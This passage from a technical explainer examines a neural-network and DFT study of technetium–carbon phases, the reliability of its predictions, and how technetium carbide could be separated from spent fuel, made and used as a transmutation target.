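The same plan would have been feasible for technetium. There are only 342 configurations with up to four carbon atoms, 251 hexagonal and 91 cubic, so the team could have computed all of them and still had more than 300 calculations left for higher carbon contents. It would have needed those calculations because structures with so few carbon atoms can show little about what happens when many are close together. Skoltech describes the training set only as small and representative.

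Another way to manage with little data is fine-tuning, which means taking a network already trained on a large general database and adjusting it with calculations for the material in question. The general database gives the network a rough model of how atoms bond, and the new calculations make it accurate for one material. Eremin, Krautsou and colleagues point out in *Data-driven assessment of thermodynamic stability and search for competing phases* that specific problems often have no ready-made data, so researchers have to create their own and should use as few calculations as possible. Roman Eremin heads the AIRI group that worked on technetium.

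### Why symmetric structures are easy to miss

Skoltech reports that the search found rare configurations that a random search would have a one-in-ten-thousand or one-in-a-million chance of finding. These odds follow from how many copies each configuration has.

In the hexagonal block, Tc₆C has six carbon atoms in 36 gaps, which allows 1,947,792 placements. An irregular configuration has 432 copies among these, so a computer that places the carbon at random would produce it about once in 4,500 attempts. Regular patterns have fewer copies. In one such pattern, every second layer of gaps is empty, and the other layers have carbon in one gap out of three, evenly spaced, with the carbon atoms in these layers directly above one another. Of the 432 symmetry operations, 72 leave this pattern unchanged, so it has only six copies (432 ÷ 72). The computer would produce it about once in 325,000 attempts,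 and 1,000 random placements would have a 0.3% chance of including it.

If carbon atoms in a metal repel each other, the lowest-energy arrangement keeps them well apart, and evenly spaced arrangements are usually symmetric. Because symmetric arrangements are rare, a random search tends to miss the structures most likely to be stable at low temperatures.

Listing the distinct configurations first removes this bias because each one appears once, however few copies it has. The network can then estimate all of them, so none is left out by chance. This is probably what Eremin means when he credits the result to "removing randomness". Training could still involve a random choice, though, since someone has to decide which few hundred structures go to DFT.

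Symmetric structures are often the ones of interest, and DFT can exploit their symmetry to run faster, but the group found that favoring them in training can make a network less accurate. *Impact of crystal structure symmetry in training datasets on GNN-based energy assessments* examined two forms of the same semiconductor, each with nearly three million possible arrangements of substituted atoms. The researchers trained networks on different selections from 1,162 structures with DFT results, and favoring highly symmetric ones could double the errors.

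*Symmetries matter!*, a short article about that work, attributes the result to the number of different surroundings that atoms have in each structure. In the regular Tc₆C pattern, all six carbon atoms have identical surroundings, and so do all 36 technetium atoms. A computationally intensive DFT calculation therefore gives the network examples of only two kinds of surroundings, whereas a configuration with no symmetry has 42, one for every atom.

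The two findings are compatible if researchers train the network on irregular structures and focus on symmetric ones when they search its predictions. The group seems to have done something like this with tungsten boride, since *Predicting & synthesizing ultra-hard materials* describes focusing on highly symmetric configurations in the prediction stage, partly to avoid false positives.

The most promising structures may differ from most of those in the training set, and the network is least reliable on such structures. Researchers usually recompute the best candidates with DFT to guard against this. Neither the abstract of the Tc–C study nor the press release mentions this step, but the study did include phonon calculations, which require relaxed versions of at least some structures.

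### The test on tungsten boride

The closest precedent for the technetium search is *Discovery of Chemically Modified Higher Tungsten Boride by Means of Hybrid GNN/DFT Approach* by Matsokin, Eremin and colleagues (2025). Higher tungsten boride is a very hard compound. *WB5−x*, an earlier study, found that its structure is disordered, with about 4.2 boron atoms per tungsten atom. Matsokin's group considered eight metals that might improve the compound by replacing some of its tungsten.

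In a block of two unit cells, the eight metals gave more than 375,000 distinct structures. The researchers fine-tuned networks on about 200 DFT calculations, a smaller share than in the technetium study, and reached errors of a few meV per atom. They chose the 200 in stages, testing each version of the network on structures unlike its training data and adding those with the largest errors to the training set. In Skoltech's *AI predicted new compounds with improved characteristics* (2025), Eremin said the trained model analysed all eight metals in a few days, whereas direct calculation could have taken years.

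Tantalum had the widest range of stable compositions and the largest predicted effect on mechanical properties. Skoltech gives the promising range as 20 to 60% tantalum. Researchers at Tomsk Polytechnic University then used an electric arc, without a vacuum chamber, to make samples with different amounts of tantalum. The samples' Vickers hardness, measured by pressing a diamond pyramid into the surface, rose with the tantalum content.

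The experiment confirms that the method led to a material that chemists can make and that has the property they wanted, but it is a weaker test of the network itself. A hardness measurement cannot show how tungsten and tantalum were arranged in the crystals, or whether the predicted energies were right to within a few meV per atom. The published abstract mentions only samples with tantalum, so the experiment did not check whether the other seven metals were worse. There is no such experiment for technetium, where the energy differences that matter are just as small.

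### Other ways to search

Materials scientists had an older method for exactly this kind of problem, the cluster expansion. It assigns each gap a number σ, which is 1 if the gap holds carbon and 0 if it is empty, and writes the energy as a sum:

E = J₀ + J₁ Σ σᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼ σᵢσⱼ + Σ Jᵢⱼₖ σᵢσⱼσₖ + …

The terms cover single carbon atoms, pairs, triples and so on. Researchers fit the coefficients J to DFT energies, with equivalent pairs or triples sharing the same coefficient. They can then compute the energy of any configuration in almost no time.

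*Equivariant graph neural network surrogates for predicting the properties of relaxed atomic configurations* (2025) argues that traditional cluster expansions work poorly when atoms leave a fixed framework, including in materials with interstitial atoms or several structures. Witman and colleagues add that the expansions become hard to construct when a material contains many elements. Neither objection is very strong for technetium. Its carbon atoms are interstitial, but they occupy a fixed set of gaps, and each gap is either filled or empty. The hexagonal block has 8 distinct pairs and 35 distinct triples of gaps, so an expansion up to triples needs only 45 coefficients, which a few hundred DFT calculations could easily determine.

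Cluster expansions are also accurate for many alloys, carbides and nitrides, according to Liu and Natarajan (2026) in *Synthesizability, hardness, and stacking order in multicomponent transition metal carbides from machine-learned potentials*. However, a graph network can learn from both kinds of stacking at once, whereas a cluster expansion needs separate coefficients for each. The network also doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which groups of atoms matter. A cluster expansion fitted to the same calculations would still have been a useful check on the network's predictions.

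Evolutionary searches start with fewer assumptions. The 2016 evolutionary search for technetium carbides let the metal atoms take any positions, so it could in principle have found a structure that is neither hexagonal nor cubic, which the AIRI and Skoltech list cannot include. But it examined less than 1% as many structures, and the newer study used blocks of up to 45 atoms, more than twice the limit in the 2016 search.

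Machine learning can also speed up evolutionary searches. Podryabinkin and colleagues, whose team included the developer of USPEX, replaced most of the DFT calculations with a machine-learned potential, a model that computes the energy of a structure and the forces on its atoms. They trained it during the search. The potential can express the energy of a new structure as a weighted sum of the energies in its training set. If any weight is greater than 1 in absolute value, the potential is extrapolating beyond that set. When a weight exceeded a somewhat higher threshold, the program ran DFT on the structure and added it to the training set. This test needs no DFT, whereas the tungsten boride team had to compute the correct energies before it could find its network's largest errors.

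Their hardest test was boron, whose crystals can have more than 100 atoms in the repeating unit. The search evaluated over 400 million structures with only about 5,000 DFT calculations. The potential's typical error was 11 meV per atom among the 100 lowest-energy structures. The team used DFT to relax every structure within 100 meV per atom of the best, so errors in the potential did not affect the final energies. But the potential could still miss structures. It reproduced only two of four boron structures that DFT puts within 8 meV per atom of each other. When it relaxed the other two, they turned into one of those it had reproduced. The energy differences between competing technetium carbides are similarly small.

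A third option is a general-purpose potential already trained on a wide range of materials. Liu and Natarajan tested one called MACE-MPA-0 on carbides. Without further training, it wrongly predicted that the well-known monocarbide of molybdenum, technetium's neighbour in the periodic table, is unstable. They then fine-tuned it on about 28,000 DFT calculations for carbides of nine metals, which reduced the error to 8 meV per atom for low-energy structures. About 5,300 of these calculations were enough to achieve most of the improvement and correct the molybdenum result. That is roughly 590 per metal, similar to the number available for technetium, though many of the structures contained several metals.

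Liu and Natarajan also found low-energy carbides whose metal layers are stacked in sequences other than hexagonal and cubic. A search limited to those two sequences would have missed them. These carbides appeared only in mixtures of metals, so they are not evidence that technetium forms similar ones. Technetium was not among the nine metals, so Liu and Natarajan's potential cannot show whether it does without new DFT calculations.

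A potential of this kind would be most useful for disordered carbon, because small blocks understate its entropy. Liu and Natarajan simulated blocks of 1,000 atoms. In the hexagonal block with 36 technetium atoms, the entropy shortfall for ideally mixed Tc₆C amounts to about 8 meV per technetium atom at 2,000 kelvin. A more accurate network would not remove this error, because it comes from the size of the block.

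## What did the study find, and how reliable is it?

The phase diagram from the Tc–C study shows two forms of technetium metal, one with hexagonal stacking of the metal atoms and one with cubic stacking, both with carbon atoms scattered through the gaps. The early version that Radion Zaripov and seven colleagues presented at the International Symposium on Technetium and Rhenium covers carbon contents up to 20 at.% and temperatures from 0 to 2,000 kelvin. It also includes, as separate points for comparison, the ordered carbides that Wang and colleagues predicted in 2016.

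The team reports in the paper's abstract that it identified the most stable arrangements of carbon in each stacking and calculated how their stability changes with temperature. Neither abstract gives the formulas of the stable phases or the transition temperatures, which are in the diagram. The abstracts therefore show what kinds of phase the study found, but not whether it found Tc₈C or Tc₆C to be stable.

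### Reading the diagram

The team drew the diagram from Gibbs free energies, each of which is the free energy F plus pressure times volume. At atmospheric pressure, the pressure-volume term is only about 0.01 meV per technetium atom.

Pure technetium changes from hexagonal to cubic stacking at a single temperature. When the metal contains carbon, the change usually spreads over a range of temperatures, in which hexagonal and cubic crystals coexist with different carbon contents. If carbon dissolves more readily in hexagonal technetium, the metal has to be hotter before it turns cubic, so the boundary on the diagram slopes upward. The boundary slopes downward if carbon dissolves more readily in the cubic form.

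An upward slope in the phase boundary could explain why Giorgi and Szklarz reported the cubic phase only above 2,108 K in 1966, 333 kelvin higher than the temperature Wang and colleagues calculated for the pure metal. The new diagram can test this only in part, because it ends at 2,000 K. It includes cubic phases below 2,000 K, which is consistent with the calculation for the pure metal. But if carbon raised the transition by the full 333 kelvin, the diagram would show no cubic phase at the carbon content of the 1966 samples, because the boundary there would be above 2,000 K. The 2016 prediction that the carbides break down into cubic technetium and graphite above 2,000 K is also just outside the diagram's range.

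Carbon may not be needed to explain the discrepancy. To a good approximation, the transition temperature of the pure metal is the energy difference between the two stackings divided by their entropy difference. The measured temperature is 19% above the calculated one, so a 19% error in that ratio would be enough to explain the gap.

### Agreement with experiments

Zaripov's group writes that the diagram "confirms and extends experimental data". The data come from *Phase equilibria at the solidus surface of the equilibrium diagram* (Eremenko, Velikanova and Bondar, 1989), a Soviet study of the phases that technetium forms with carbon and a third metal. The new diagram includes their homogeneity regions, the ranges of carbon content over which a material stays a single phase.

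An ordered carbide has a fixed formula, so it appears on a phase diagram as a vertical line. Calculations at absolute zero had produced a few such lines, but experiments had found regions. Scattered carbon resolves this conflict because it lets the metal hold any amount of carbon up to a limit. The team credits its agreement with experiment to the phonon calculations and the configurational entropy, both of which a convex hull at absolute zero leaves out.

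This agreement is more about where the phases occur than what they are. Wang and colleagues cite the 1989 study as an example of experimental work that accepted TcC as a real compound. A region that Eremenko and colleagues attributed to a cubic carbide could match a calculated region of cubic technetium with scattered carbon, and the two groups would still disagree about which phase it contains.

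Temperature also complicates the comparison. Pure technetium melts at about 2,430 K. If the Soviet group heated its samples nearly to the solidus, the temperature at which a solid begins to melt, then the carbon contents it measured apply to temperatures above the new diagram's range. Metals usually dissolve more carbon when hotter, so the measured regions should then be wider than the calculated ones. Still, the 1989 data provide a more independent test, because Konstantin German, who worked on the 2005 experiments, the 2016 paper and the symposium abstract, had no part in the Soviet study.

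Zaripov's group claims less about the ordered carbides. It writes that the diagram allows "direct comparison" with the USPEX predictions, but does not say that the diagram confirms them. Comparison is difficult for Tc₈C in hexagonal technetium because the block with 36 metal atoms cannot have that composition.

The limit near 17 at.% comes from German's 2005 samples, which the symposium abstract does not mention. The hexagonal block can represent 16.3 at.% carbon, with seven carbon atoms, or 18.2 at.%, with eight, but nothing in between. A calculated limit also depends on the energy of graphite, where the surplus carbon goes. In the simple model with an insertion energy of 0.3 eV, the metal holds up to 13 at.% carbon at 2,000 K. Lowering graphite's energy by 43 meV per atom, to correct for the attraction between its layers, reduces this to 10.7 at.%. The same correction reduces the limit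 at 1,000 K from 2.9 to 1.8 at.%. A calculation could therefore give exactly 17 at.% because of the reference energy chosen.

### How long the carbon stays in order

If the carbon mixes ideally and vibrations make no difference, scattering it has to raise the energy by at least these amounts for an ordered carbide to remain stable:

| Temperature | Tc₈C, meV per technetium atom | Tc₆C, meV per technetium atom |
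|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 10 | 12 |
| 1,000 K | 32 | 39 |
| 2,000 K | 65 | 78 |

The 2016 energies give a rough estimate of the actual energy needed to disorder the carbon atoms. A single carbon atom in a block of 16 technetium atoms has an energy of −0.02 eV relative to graphite. In Tc₈C, the energy is −0.12 eV per carbon atom, or eight times −0.015 eV. If each scattered carbon atom had the same energy as the single atom, disordering Tc₈C would take 0.10 eV per carbon atom, or 12.5 meV per technetium atom. The disordered form would then be stable above about 390 K. The same estimate for Tc₆C gives about 350 K.

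These temperatures are probably too low, because some scattered atoms end up in neighbouring gaps, where they are likely to repel each other and raise the energy of the disordered phase. But the estimate makes it plausible that disordered phases cover much of the diagram. It may also explain why nobody has identified an ordered technetium carbide beyond doubt, since carbon atoms may move too slowly at a few hundred kelvin to form an ordered arrangement.

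Better-known carbides behave in a similar way. According to Liu and Natarajan, most metals in groups 4 to 6 of the periodic table, just to the left of technetium, form carbides with many empty carbon sites. These sites form regular patterns at low temperature and become disordered at high temperature. A lower carbon content can also make hexagonal close-packed stacking stable in these metals. A hexagonal technetium phase with a little scattered carbon would continue the trend.

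### What the network's error affects

In the 2016 calculation, Tc₈C and Tc₆C were more stable than their competitors by about 2 meV. Skoltech puts the network's error at a few meV per atom, which is at least as large, so the network's predictions alone cannot show whether either carbide is stable.

Picking the lowest of many predictions makes this worse, because it favours structures whose energy the network has underestimated. The hexagonal list has 4,978 configurations of Tc₆C. If the errors were independent and followed a bell curve with a typical size of 3 meV per atom, the largest underestimate among these configurations would be about 11 meV per atom. Among the 221,501 configurations of Tc₄C, it would be about 14 meV per atom. The real figures are probably smaller, because similar structures tend to have similar errors. A DFT recheck would have to include every structure whose predicted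 energy is within such a margin of the lowest.

The free energy of a disordered phase suffers much less. It is a sum over thousands of configurations, so random errors largely cancel. They do not cancel completely, because an underestimated energy adds more to the sum than an equal overestimate takes away. This lowers the free energy of a block by roughly

s² ÷ 2kT

where s is the typical error in the energy of the whole block. For Tc₆C, with 42 atoms and an error of 3 meV per atom, s is 126 meV. At 2,000 K the free energy comes out 46 meV too low for the block, or 1.3 meV per technetium atom. At 1,000 K the error is 2.6 meV per technetium atom. The cubic block has an error of nearly the same size, so the boundary between hexagonal and cubic technetium hardly moves.

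The entropy shortfall of the small blocks has a similar effect if the team took the entropy directly from its lists of configurations. For Tc₆C at 2,000 K, the shortfall is about 9 meV per technetium atom in the cubic block and 8 meV in the hexagonal one, so most of it cancels in a comparison of the two stackings. It doesn't cancel in a comparison of a disordered phase with an ordered one, so the calculated temperature at which Tc₆C becomes disordered would be about 12% too high.

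The boundary between the two disordered phases is therefore more reliable than the ranking of ordered carbides, which is the weakest part of any such study. Skoltech's announcement nevertheless stresses the discovery of rare individual structures.

### DFT's own error

The network was trained on DFT results, so even if it matched DFT exactly, it would reproduce DFT's errors. Researchers who predict carbide stability allow for these errors in different ways. The review *Research Progress and Prospects of Ultra-High-Temperature Ceramics* describes a model by Qureshi and colleagues for carbides that contain several metals. Like the simple estimates for technetium, it combines DFT energies with ideal mixing entropy. The model predicts that the metals form a single phase if the result is negative and separate if it is positive, but Qureshi's group treats a band of 20 meV per atom as uncertain.

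The energies that matter for technetium are small by this standard:

| Quantity | Size, meV per atom |
|---|---|
| Advantage of Tc₈C or Tc₆C over its competitors, from Wang and colleagues | about 2 |
| Error of the neural network, from Skoltech | a few |
| Energy released when Tc₆C forms from metal and graphite, from Wang and colleagues | 15 |
| Uncertain band in the model by Qureshi and colleagues | 20 |
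| Typical DFT error between chemically similar solids, from Bartel and colleagues | about 40 |
| Typical DFT error for forming a compound from its elements, from Bartel and colleagues | 100–200 |

DFT cannot show whether Tc₆C forms at absolute zero, given the 20 meV error band. The evidence that hot technetium dissolves carbon is stronger. At the composition of Tc₆C, ideal disorder lowers the free energy by about 67 meV per atom at 2,000 K, which leaves some room for error even after subtracting the energy needed to scatter the carbon. German's samples also expanded as they took up carbon, which supports this conclusion.

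DFT errors should be smallest in the comparison between hexagonal and cubic technetium. Both contain the same elements, each metal atom has 12 metal neighbours in either stacking, and graphite's energy cancels when the carbon contents are equal. The usual error estimate of 40 meV is probably too high here, but it would take calculations with a second exchange–correlation approximation to show by how much.

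### Vibrations

The team could not have computed the vibrations of every configuration with DFT. To find the vibrations of a 45-atom block with no symmetry, a program has to move each atom both ways along three axes, which takes 270 calculations. Doing this for every configuration would take more than 80 million. The team almost certainly calculated the vibrations of selected structures and applied the results to others.

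A recent test on other carbides gives this shortcut some support. Lebeda, Drahokoupil and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Universal Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Temperature-Dependent Elasticity*, modelled two carbides that each contain five metals. They built six 512-atom blocks of each carbide, with a different random arrangement of the metals in each block. Stiffness typically varied by only 0.5 to 0.6% between blocks. Vibration frequencies grow with the square root of stiffness, so this would change the free energy by a little over 1 meV per atom at 2,000 K. However, the test does not show whether an ordered carbide vibrates like a disordered one, because all the arrangements were random and carbon filled every gap.

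Lebeda and colleagues ran the benchmark mainly to measure the errors of nine general-purpose machine-learned potentials, which they used without extra training. They stretched and sheared simulated crystals at 300 to 1,200 K and compared their stiffness with values from published simulations that used DFT for every step. The average error ranged from 5.7% for the best potential to 18.7% for the worst. Averaged over the nine potentials, the error was 6.6% for zirconium carbide and 20.1% for tantalum carbide.

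Most of the errors had the same sign, which matters more for a phase diagram than their size. At 300 K, the potentials underestimated one of the main elastic constants in 97% of cases. Part of this underestimate may come from the reference simulations, whose crystals were 0.4 to 1.2% smaller in each direction than other DFT calculations predict. But if a potential made one technetium phase 10% too soft and treated the other correctly, the soft phase's vibrational frequencies would be about 5% too low. At 2,000 K, this would lower its free energy by about 27 meV per atom, whereas an equal error in both phases would cancel out when their free energies are compared.

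Lebeda and colleagues also cite earlier benchmarks in which models with small errors in energy and force still got the curvature of the energy wrong. The curvature, which is how sharply the energy rises when atoms move from their resting places, determines how the atoms vibrate. An error of only a few meV per atom in the energies of resting structures is therefore weak evidence that a model predicts vibrations accurately.

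These percentages do not apply directly to the technetium study, because the benchmark did not include technetium or test formation energies, and because the AIRI group trained its network on the material it was studying. It is also unclear from the abstract whether the forces for the phonon calculations came from DFT or from a learned model. If they came from DFT, the remaining sources of error are DFT itself, the choice of structures and the treatment of atoms as masses on ideal springs. That last approximation gets less accurate as the crystal heats up, and the change to cubic stacking occurs at a high temperature.

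### Structures outside the search

If the blocks were free to change shape during relaxation, the search could have found the orthorhombic phase that German's group reported in 2005, which is a slightly stretched form of hexagonal technetium. It could not have found other ways of stacking the metal layers.

Some carbides mix hexagonal and cubic stacking. *Exploration of Hexagonal, Layered Carbides and Nitrides as Ultra-High Temperature Ceramics* (2025) labels each metal layer h or c, depending on whether the layers on either side follow the hexagonal or cubic pattern. DFT calculations put layered carbides of this kind on the convex hull for hafnium, molybdenum, niobium, tantalum and zirconium. The tantalum one is Ta₄C₃, whose layers repeat in the sequence hcch.

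Molybdenum is technetium's neighbour in the periodic table, so mixed stacking is plausible. But Ta₄C₃ has 43 at.% carbon, more than twice the upper limit of the technetium search, and technetium with little carbon may behave differently. Mixed sequences are most likely to matter near the boundary between the two phases, where hexagonal and cubic technetium have almost the same free energy. The simplest mixed sequence alternates h and c and repeats every four layers. It would fit into a block of 36 technetium atoms, so the same method could include it with a modest amount of computation.

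The limit of 20 at.% carbon also affects the results below it, because a phase with 14 at.% carbon might separate into technetium metal and a carbide with more than 20 at.% carbon. The diagram is correct near its right-hand edge only if no stable carbide exists between 20 at.% carbon and pure graphite.

### The comparison with an open database

Skoltech contrasts the search with "the few hundred unstable structures" for technetium and carbon in one of the largest open databases, which it does not name. The Materials Project, a public database run from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, has an entry of this kind for the disputed monocarbide with the rock-salt structure, in which each technetium atom has six carbon neighbours 2.17 Å away. Such an entry describes only a calculation, so a database can include compounds that nobody has made.

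*Sustainability-Driven Exploration of Topological Material* (2023) lists Materials Project data that place rock-salt TcC 0.65 eV per atom above the convex hull. Wang and colleagues calculated only 0.135 eV per atom for the monocarbide, but they chose between the rock-salt and tungsten carbide structures for each metal, so their figure may be for the latter. If the database value is right, rock-salt TcC is unstable by several times DFT's usual error, which is stronger theoretical evidence against the old compound than the 2016 value was.

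A second TcC entry, with carbon in tetrahedral gaps, is 0.56 eV per atom above the hull. It is also very unstable, but it is 0.18 eV per carbon atom more stable than the rock-salt form, which is a reason to check the assumption that carbon occupies only octahedral gaps. Tetrahedral gaps are too small for carbon unless the metal expands a great deal, which is easier when carbon makes up half of the atoms than when it makes up a tenth. Octahedral gaps are therefore still the better guess for low-carbon technetium, and DFT calculations on a few structures could confirm this.

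The contrast between a few hundred structures and more than 330,000 shows that the database had hardly covered low-carbon technetium, but it doesn't measure how many stable materials the new search found. At absolute zero, only the lowest-energy structure at each composition can be stable. The hexagonal block allows nine compositions and the cubic block eight, with Tc₄C in both, so at most 16 of the 332,086 structures can be stable at that temperature, barring exact ties in energy.

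The database also sets a low standard for stability. If all of its technetium–carbon compounds are unstable, its hull is a straight line between technetium and graphite, so any structure with a negative formation energy would count as a new stable compound. Tc₁₀C would count, although it is less stable than a mixture of Tc₈C and technetium metal.

### Work since the announcement

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have independently recalculated the diagram or published a reply to it. Machine-learning studies of carbides have continued, but the two closest ones from 2026, by Liu and Natarajan and by Lebeda and colleagues, did not include technetium. Another group could test the ordered phases without repeating the search by taking the lowest-energy structure at each of the 16 compositions, along with a few structures close to it in energy, and recomputing them with a different exchange–correlation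 approximation and a better treatment of graphite.

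## Could these carbides be made and used in practice?

Chemists can make low-carbon technetium carbide in small amounts, but not yet by a method suited to a reprocessing plant. They also know little about how it would behave in groundwater or in a reactor. A plant would first have to separate the technetium from spent fuel. The phase diagram of technetium and carbon doesn't help with that step, because the technetium is then in an acid solution, bonded to oxygen and mixed with dozens of other elements.

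### The path through a reprocessing plant

Most reprocessing plants use PUREX, a method from the 1950s. Operators chop up the fuel, dissolve it in nitric acid and mix the solution with an oily liquid that contains tributyl phosphate (TBP). Uranium and plutonium move into the oil. Most fission products stay in the acid, but technetium is awkward because some of it moves into the oil too.

Boitsova (2016) reviews technetium's behaviour in *Иммобилизация технеция в устойчивые к выщелачиванию сплавы*, a dissertation from the Khlopin Radium Institute in St Petersburg. Nitric acid turns nearly all the technetium into pertechnetate. About 2.5% stays undissolved in metallic grains, compared with 10% in the 2007 Russian–French review.

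The oil accepts only complexes with no overall charge. Uranium in the acid is a uranyl ion with two positive charges, so it normally takes two negative nitrate ions along with it. Pertechnetate has the same charge as nitrate and can replace one of them:

UO₂²⁺ + NO₃⁻ + TcO₄⁻ + 2 TBP → UO₂(NO₃)(TcO₄)·2TBP

Zirconium and plutonium ions with four positive charges carry technetium into the oil in the same way, with three nitrates and one pertechnetate. At the International Symposium on Technetium and Rhenium in 2025, Afanasiev and colleagues reported that with zirconium present, technetium was 25 to 37 times as concentrated in the oil as in the acid.

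Safiulina and colleagues want to use this effect to recover technetium from the acid that remains after the plant has extracted uranium and plutonium. Their test solution contained about as much zirconium as Afanasiev's, but seven extraction stages recovered only 80% of the technetium, and nearly complete recovery took ten stages and a different ratio of oil to acid. If technetium is 25 times as concentrated in the oil as in the acid, a single stage with equal volumes should recover 96%. The form of the zirconium may explain the discrepancy, since its ions can link into pairs and larger clusters. Safiulina's group found that a third liquid layer formed when such clusters were present.

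Nitrate competes with pertechnetate for places in these complexes, so stronger acid drives technetium back out of the oil. The French plants UP2 and UP3 wash the oil with nitric acid at 3 to 3.5 moles per litre, and the British plant THORP, now closed, used 1.5 to 2. The French plants do this before they separate plutonium from uranium. That separation relies on hydrazine to keep plutonium in a form that leaves the oil, and technetium makes hydrazine break down faster. Plants therefore have a reason to remove technetium early even if nobody plans to transmute it.

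The Mayak plant instead adds DTPA, a compound that binds metal ions. However, DTPA and technetium form a solid that barely dissolves, which Belova and German identified in a deposit from the extraction equipment.

Once the technetium is in a separate solution, chemists still have to turn it into a solid. Ion-exchange resins can capture it, but they work less well in acid. One resin captured 99% of the technetium from a neutral solution but 77% from nitric acid at 2 moles per litre. Releasing the technetium from the resin took acid at 12 moles per litre. Boitsova prefers to precipitate the technetium directly with a complex of iron and phenanthroline, an organic molecule. This removed 95 to 98% of the technetium from nitric acid at 0.5 to 1 mole per litre. The method suits a demonstration plant designed for Zheleznogorsk in Siberia, whose technetium stream would contain 0.8 to 1 mole of acid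 per litre.

Some technetium is lost at each step before the furnace. In the Zheleznogorsk process, washing recovers about 94% of the technetium that went into the oil with the uranium. If 2.5% of the technetium stays in the metallic grains, washing recovers 94% of the rest, and precipitation captures 96% of what was recovered, then 88% reaches the furnace. If 10% stays in the grains, 81% reaches it. A large reactor makes 21 kilograms of technetium a year, so between 2.5 and 4 kilograms would end up in other waste, regardless of how stable the carbide was.

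### Making the carbide

The most direct route from dissolved technetium to carbide uses a precipitant that also supplies the carbon. Chemists add a large, positively charged organic ion, which forms a poorly soluble salt with pertechnetate. Heating the salt in an inert gas breaks up the organic ion. Some of its carbon stays with the technetium, and much of the rest leaves as amines and carbon dioxide.

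According to *Precipitation of Poorly Soluble Technetium Compounds from Model Radioactive Waste*, the precipitant should contain no arsenic or phosphorus, because these interfere with turning the remaining waste into glass. The salt it forms also must not take up nitrate as it crystallises, or it could become explosive. Tetraalkylammonium ions, which have four carbon chains around a nitrogen atom, meet these conditions if the chains have three to five carbon atoms.

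The doctoral summary *Химические и экологические аспекты поведения соединений технеция* (German, 2022) recommends the version with five-carbon chains. That version's technetium salt turned into a cubic carbide in argon, but into pure metal in argon with 6% hydrogen. The carbide had 0.15 to 0.39 carbon atoms per technetium atom (13 to 28 at.% carbon), depending on how fast the argon flowed. The upper end is about twice the carbon content of Tc₆C and beyond the range of the new phase diagram.

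Much of that carbon may have been between the crystals rather than inside them. The crystals' unit cell had an edge of 3.98 Å, which gives a volume of 15.76 Å³ per technetium atom. German's samples from 2005 stopped expanding and began to contain free carbon at almost exactly that volume.

The composition remains just as uncertain after the newest work. Khanin and colleagues made carbide from two other organic salts and describe it as TcₓC with x of at least 6, or at most 14 at.% carbon. Sitanskaia used the same two salts but gives x as at most 6, or at least 14 at.% carbon. Both report a length of 4.01 Å, which Sitanskaia takes as the edge of the unit cell and Khanin's group takes as the distance between technetium and carbon atoms. Sitanskaia's reading is more plausible, because a carbon atom in an octahedral gap of a cell that size would be only about 2 Å from the nearest technetium atoms.

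Other routes supply the carbon as a gas. Volkov reports making the carbide by heating pertechnetates or technetium concentrates in methane at up to 1,000 °C. Heating the product in hydrogen removes the carbon. In a reactor that slows neutrons with a metal hydride, as in the Hanford test, hydrogen leaking from the hydride could therefore remove carbon from a hot carbide target. Sitanskaia's method, vapour-phase cementation, gives a product similar to the one made from the organic salts.

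Sitanskaia writes that current methods for making technetium carbide do not meet radiation safety standards and are "far from industrially applicable". The phase diagram could help improve them by showing which temperatures and carbon contents should give a single phase. But the diagram describes a material at equilibrium, and a salt that decomposes within hours below 1,000 °C may never reach equilibrium.

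### Imitations without the radioactivity

Chemists often test a procedure on rhenium before they risk technetium, because the two elements have similar chemistry. German's group did this with its organic salts, most of which have the same crystal structure for both metals. Unlike the rhenium salts, the technetium salts decomposed at lower temperatures after long storage, because their own radiation had damaged them. Volgin and colleagues also found that technetium and rhenium leached differently from the same alloy in nitric acid, so they question the use of rhenium in such tests. Rhenium is an even worse substitute for carbides, since the 2016 structure search found no stable rhenium carbide.

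A group at Kyoto University used technetium's two neighbours in the periodic table instead. Molybdenum has 42 electrons per atom and ruthenium has 44, so an equal mixture has 43 on average, the same as technetium. The group set out to imitate technetium metal, but carbon entered the crystals. *Molybdenum–Ruthenium–Carbon Solid-Solution Alloy Nanoparticles*, by Okazoe, Kusada and colleagues, describes the result as a possible "pseudo-technetium carbide".

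The researchers broke down molybdenum and ruthenium compounds in an organic liquid at 330 °C, then heated the product to 800 °C in helium with 4% hydrogen. This produced particles with the two metals evenly mixed. The closest match to technetium had 53% molybdenum, 47% ruthenium and 0.41 carbon atoms per metal atom. In DFT calculations, its electrons had almost the same distribution of energies as those of technetium with the same amount of carbon (similarity index 0.96).

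The group also compared superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance at very low temperatures. The resistance of the mixed carbide began to drop at 4.1 kelvin, close to the 3.8 kelvin reported for cubic technetium carbide. However, particle size also affects the transition temperature, which weakens this agreement as evidence. Cubic molybdenum carbide becomes superconducting at 12 kelvin in bulk but at 6.4 kelvin as nanoparticles, and the mixed carbide's crystals were only about 3 nanometres across.

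The molybdenum-ruthenium imitation contains 29 at.% carbon, about twice as much as Tc₆C. It could help physicists study the electrons in such a material without a radiation laboratory. It cannot replace technetium in corrosion tests, because molybdenum and ruthenium each react with water and oxygen in their own way, even if their average resembles technetium.

### Does carbide ease self-shielding?

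Wang and colleagues suggest that the expanded lattice of a carbide could reduce self-shielding by the outer layer of a target. It does, but only very slightly. In their calculations, each technetium atom takes up 7.7% more space in Tc₆C than in the metal, so a cubic centimetre contains 7.2% fewer technetium atoms. Measured volumes give a reduction of about 9%.

In a thick target, the number of neutrons captured at a strong resonance grows roughly with the square root of the amount of technetium in their path. A 7% lower density therefore gives each atom only about 4% more resonance captures, and because the target also contains 7% less technetium, it converts slightly less in total. Making a metal target 7% thinner would reduce self-shielding by the same amount.

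Free carbon would make a larger difference. German's laboratory has made Tc₆C with up to 20% free carbon. If that figure is by weight, graphite fills more than half of the volume:

| Target material | Technetium, grams per cm³ | Average path of a neutron at the 5.6 eV resonance, mm |
|---|---|---|
| Metal | 11.5 | 0.036 |
| Tc₆C | 10.4 | 0.039 |
| Technetium dioxide | about 5 | 0.08 |
| Tc₆C with 20% graphite by weight | about 4.8 | 0.086 |

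In a target of the same size, each technetium atom would undergo about 50% more resonance captures in the mixture with graphite than in metal. But for the same amount of technetium, the mixture would need more than twice the space, which is scarce in the high-flux part of a reactor. Destroying a large reactor's annual output of technetium would require keeping about 330 kilograms under irradiation, which would fill 29 litres as metal, 32 litres as Tc₆C and 69 litres as the mixture.

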